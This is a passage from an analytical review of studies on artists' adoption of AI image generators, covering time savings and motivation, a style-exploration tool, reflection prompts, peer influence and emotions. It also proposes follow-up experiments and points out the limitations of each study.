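Chen and colleagues also recorded the artists at work and had experts score the unfinished pictures every 15 minutes. With AI, the average picture scored as high after 15 minutes as the average handmade picture did after an hour. After an hour, more work with AI added very little, and many artists stopped around then. The researchers conclude that AI weakened the motivation to make something excellent. Their better evidence is that artists stopped when further work brought little improvement, both with and without AI. They also cite the 36% of artists who scored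 lower on their second picture than on their first, but this is weak evidence by itself, because about half of any group would do so through ordinary variation, even without AI.

This is the strongest evidence for the pragmatic phase. The tool saved time, and most artists took advantage of this even though the prizes rewarded quality, not speed. Artists who finished early in this experiment kept the time they had saved, so a saved half hour could make them glad of the tool. In a game studio, the employer can fill that half hour with more drawings, which could leave an illustrator worse off.

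The 79% is much weaker evidence of how many artists would choose AI in their own work. Around 80% of the participants had already used a chatbot or an image generator, and people who object to AI on principle had little reason to sign up. Participants' names would not appear on the pictures, and no client could blacklist them. Chen and colleagues also combined professionals with students, so the figure does not apply to professionals alone. Still, about 35 people drew by hand despite having a free tool, instructions and a chance at a large prize, and it would have been useful to ask them why.

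### Can a tool make artists reflect?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Style Replication to Style Exploration*, tested whether a tool's design can encourage something like the reflection of the last phase. They worked with professional illustrators and concept artists in three steps.

The study began with interviews of ten artists, all based in East Asia. Some used AI for ideas or materials, but none used it to develop their own style. One said they used AI only when a client had clear requests, because seeing generated pictures made their ideas "get locked in too easily". Much like the Chinese painters, these artists kept AI out of the most personal part of their work.

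Wang and colleagues then built a system for such artists. It describes the composition, colours, mood and other elements of a picture the artist admires. The artist chooses which elements to borrow, and the system produces several variations on the artist's own work, explaining what changed in each. AI characters playing a professional artist, a fan and a member of the general audience then comment on the result.

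Sixteen artists tried this system and an ordinary one that copied the style of one picture onto another. The ordinary system is also an AI tool, so the experiment shows the effect of the design, not of AI as such. On a seven-point scale, the artists rated their sense of control 0.88 points higher with the new system and their reflection 0.96 points higher. Both differences are large relative to the variation in ratings (0.85 and 0.92 standard deviations). With only 16 people, the true effects could be much smaller, and the artists could easily tell which system the researchers had designed.

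Four of the artists then used the new system for two weeks, averaging about ten hours each. One illustrator, who had believed that a series of pictures had to stay in one style, found that it could work well in another. A concept artist noticed how little their past style had varied, and another saw that their earlier work lacked strong lighting. There was no comparison group, and the artists wrote a diary entry after each session, which itself prompts reflection. All four had taken part in both earlier studies, so they were probably unusually well disposed towards the project.

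The artists were reflecting on style, not on whether to use AI. If anything, the system weakened the limits they already had. Artists who had kept AI away from their style spent two weeks using it for their style, and one imagined making it part of their everyday browsing for references. So reflection doesn't have to lead artists to restrict AI, and can persuade them to use it for something they had reserved for themselves, provided they feel in control.

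Reminders to reflect can also improve the pictures, at least for students. In *Supporting creative agency*, Zhu (2026) reminded about 40 of 80 Chinese art students to think about their own process as they worked with AI. Experts rated their pictures higher than the other students' on subject matter, style and composition, by between 0.63 and 1.30 standard deviations. Zhu measured the quality and variety of the work, but not whether the reminders changed how much of it the students wanted to leave to AI.

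### Peers and feelings

Peer influence is the link these records and experiments test least. On Pixiv, people who drew by hand and people who used AI mostly kept to their own groups. According to Wei and Tyson, artists who drew by hand left about five times as many comments on human-made pictures as on AI ones. This fits the painters' description of communities splitting into two camps. But AI users also talked less in general, and people tend to comment on the work of those they already know, so the split may be partly habit.

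The policies of the two Chinese sites come closer to a test, since a site that launches a generator or bans AI art publicly takes a side, and artists responded as if that mattered. But a ban also removes competitors and a generator adds them, so artists could have reacted the same way without caring what anyone thought of AI. The increase in activity after the ban may not have lasted. Fu's summary of the study (2026) describes it as holding "at least in the short term".

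Zhu surveyed 450 Chinese art students and found that those who felt more social influence were more likely to trust AI and to intend to use it. Students one standard deviation higher in social influence scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in intention, counting both the direct link and the one through trust. All of them had already used AI, so the survey can't show what first persuaded them. The link could also arise because students who like AI notice more encouragement to use it.

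In Makridis's data, artists who often used AI reported both more job satisfaction and more burnout. Much of this pattern faded when Makridis allowed for stable differences between people, so it came largely from the kinds of people and jobs involved, and less from artists feeling different as they used AI more. Excitement or anger could still affect adoption, since satisfaction and burnout change slowly and the painters described sharper emotions.

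Chen and colleagues, Zhu, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing what an artist's peers did or how the artist felt affected adoption. Wang and colleagues' artificial audience came closest, but the four artists in the field study spent only about 9% of their time on it, and one said they would trust it more if it drew on real audience data.

Chen and colleagues could have tested peer influence with a small change to their experiment. They were already recording the artists at work, so they could have told half of them that other illustrators would watch the recordings. If far fewer than 79% of that half used the generator, fear of disapproval would be holding artists back. If more did, they would be afraid of looking out of date. To test whether artists learn from each other, the researchers could show some of them a recording of a respected colleague using the tool well.

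The effects of feelings are harder to test. Researchers could have some illustrators read about a studio that replaced its artists and others read about one that hired more, then offer everyone the same generator. This could show whether a passing fear changes what an illustrator tries that afternoon. But the mood from a news story fades within the hour, while some of the painters were angry or worried for months. Studying the effects of lasting anger would take repeated measurements during artists' ordinary working lives.
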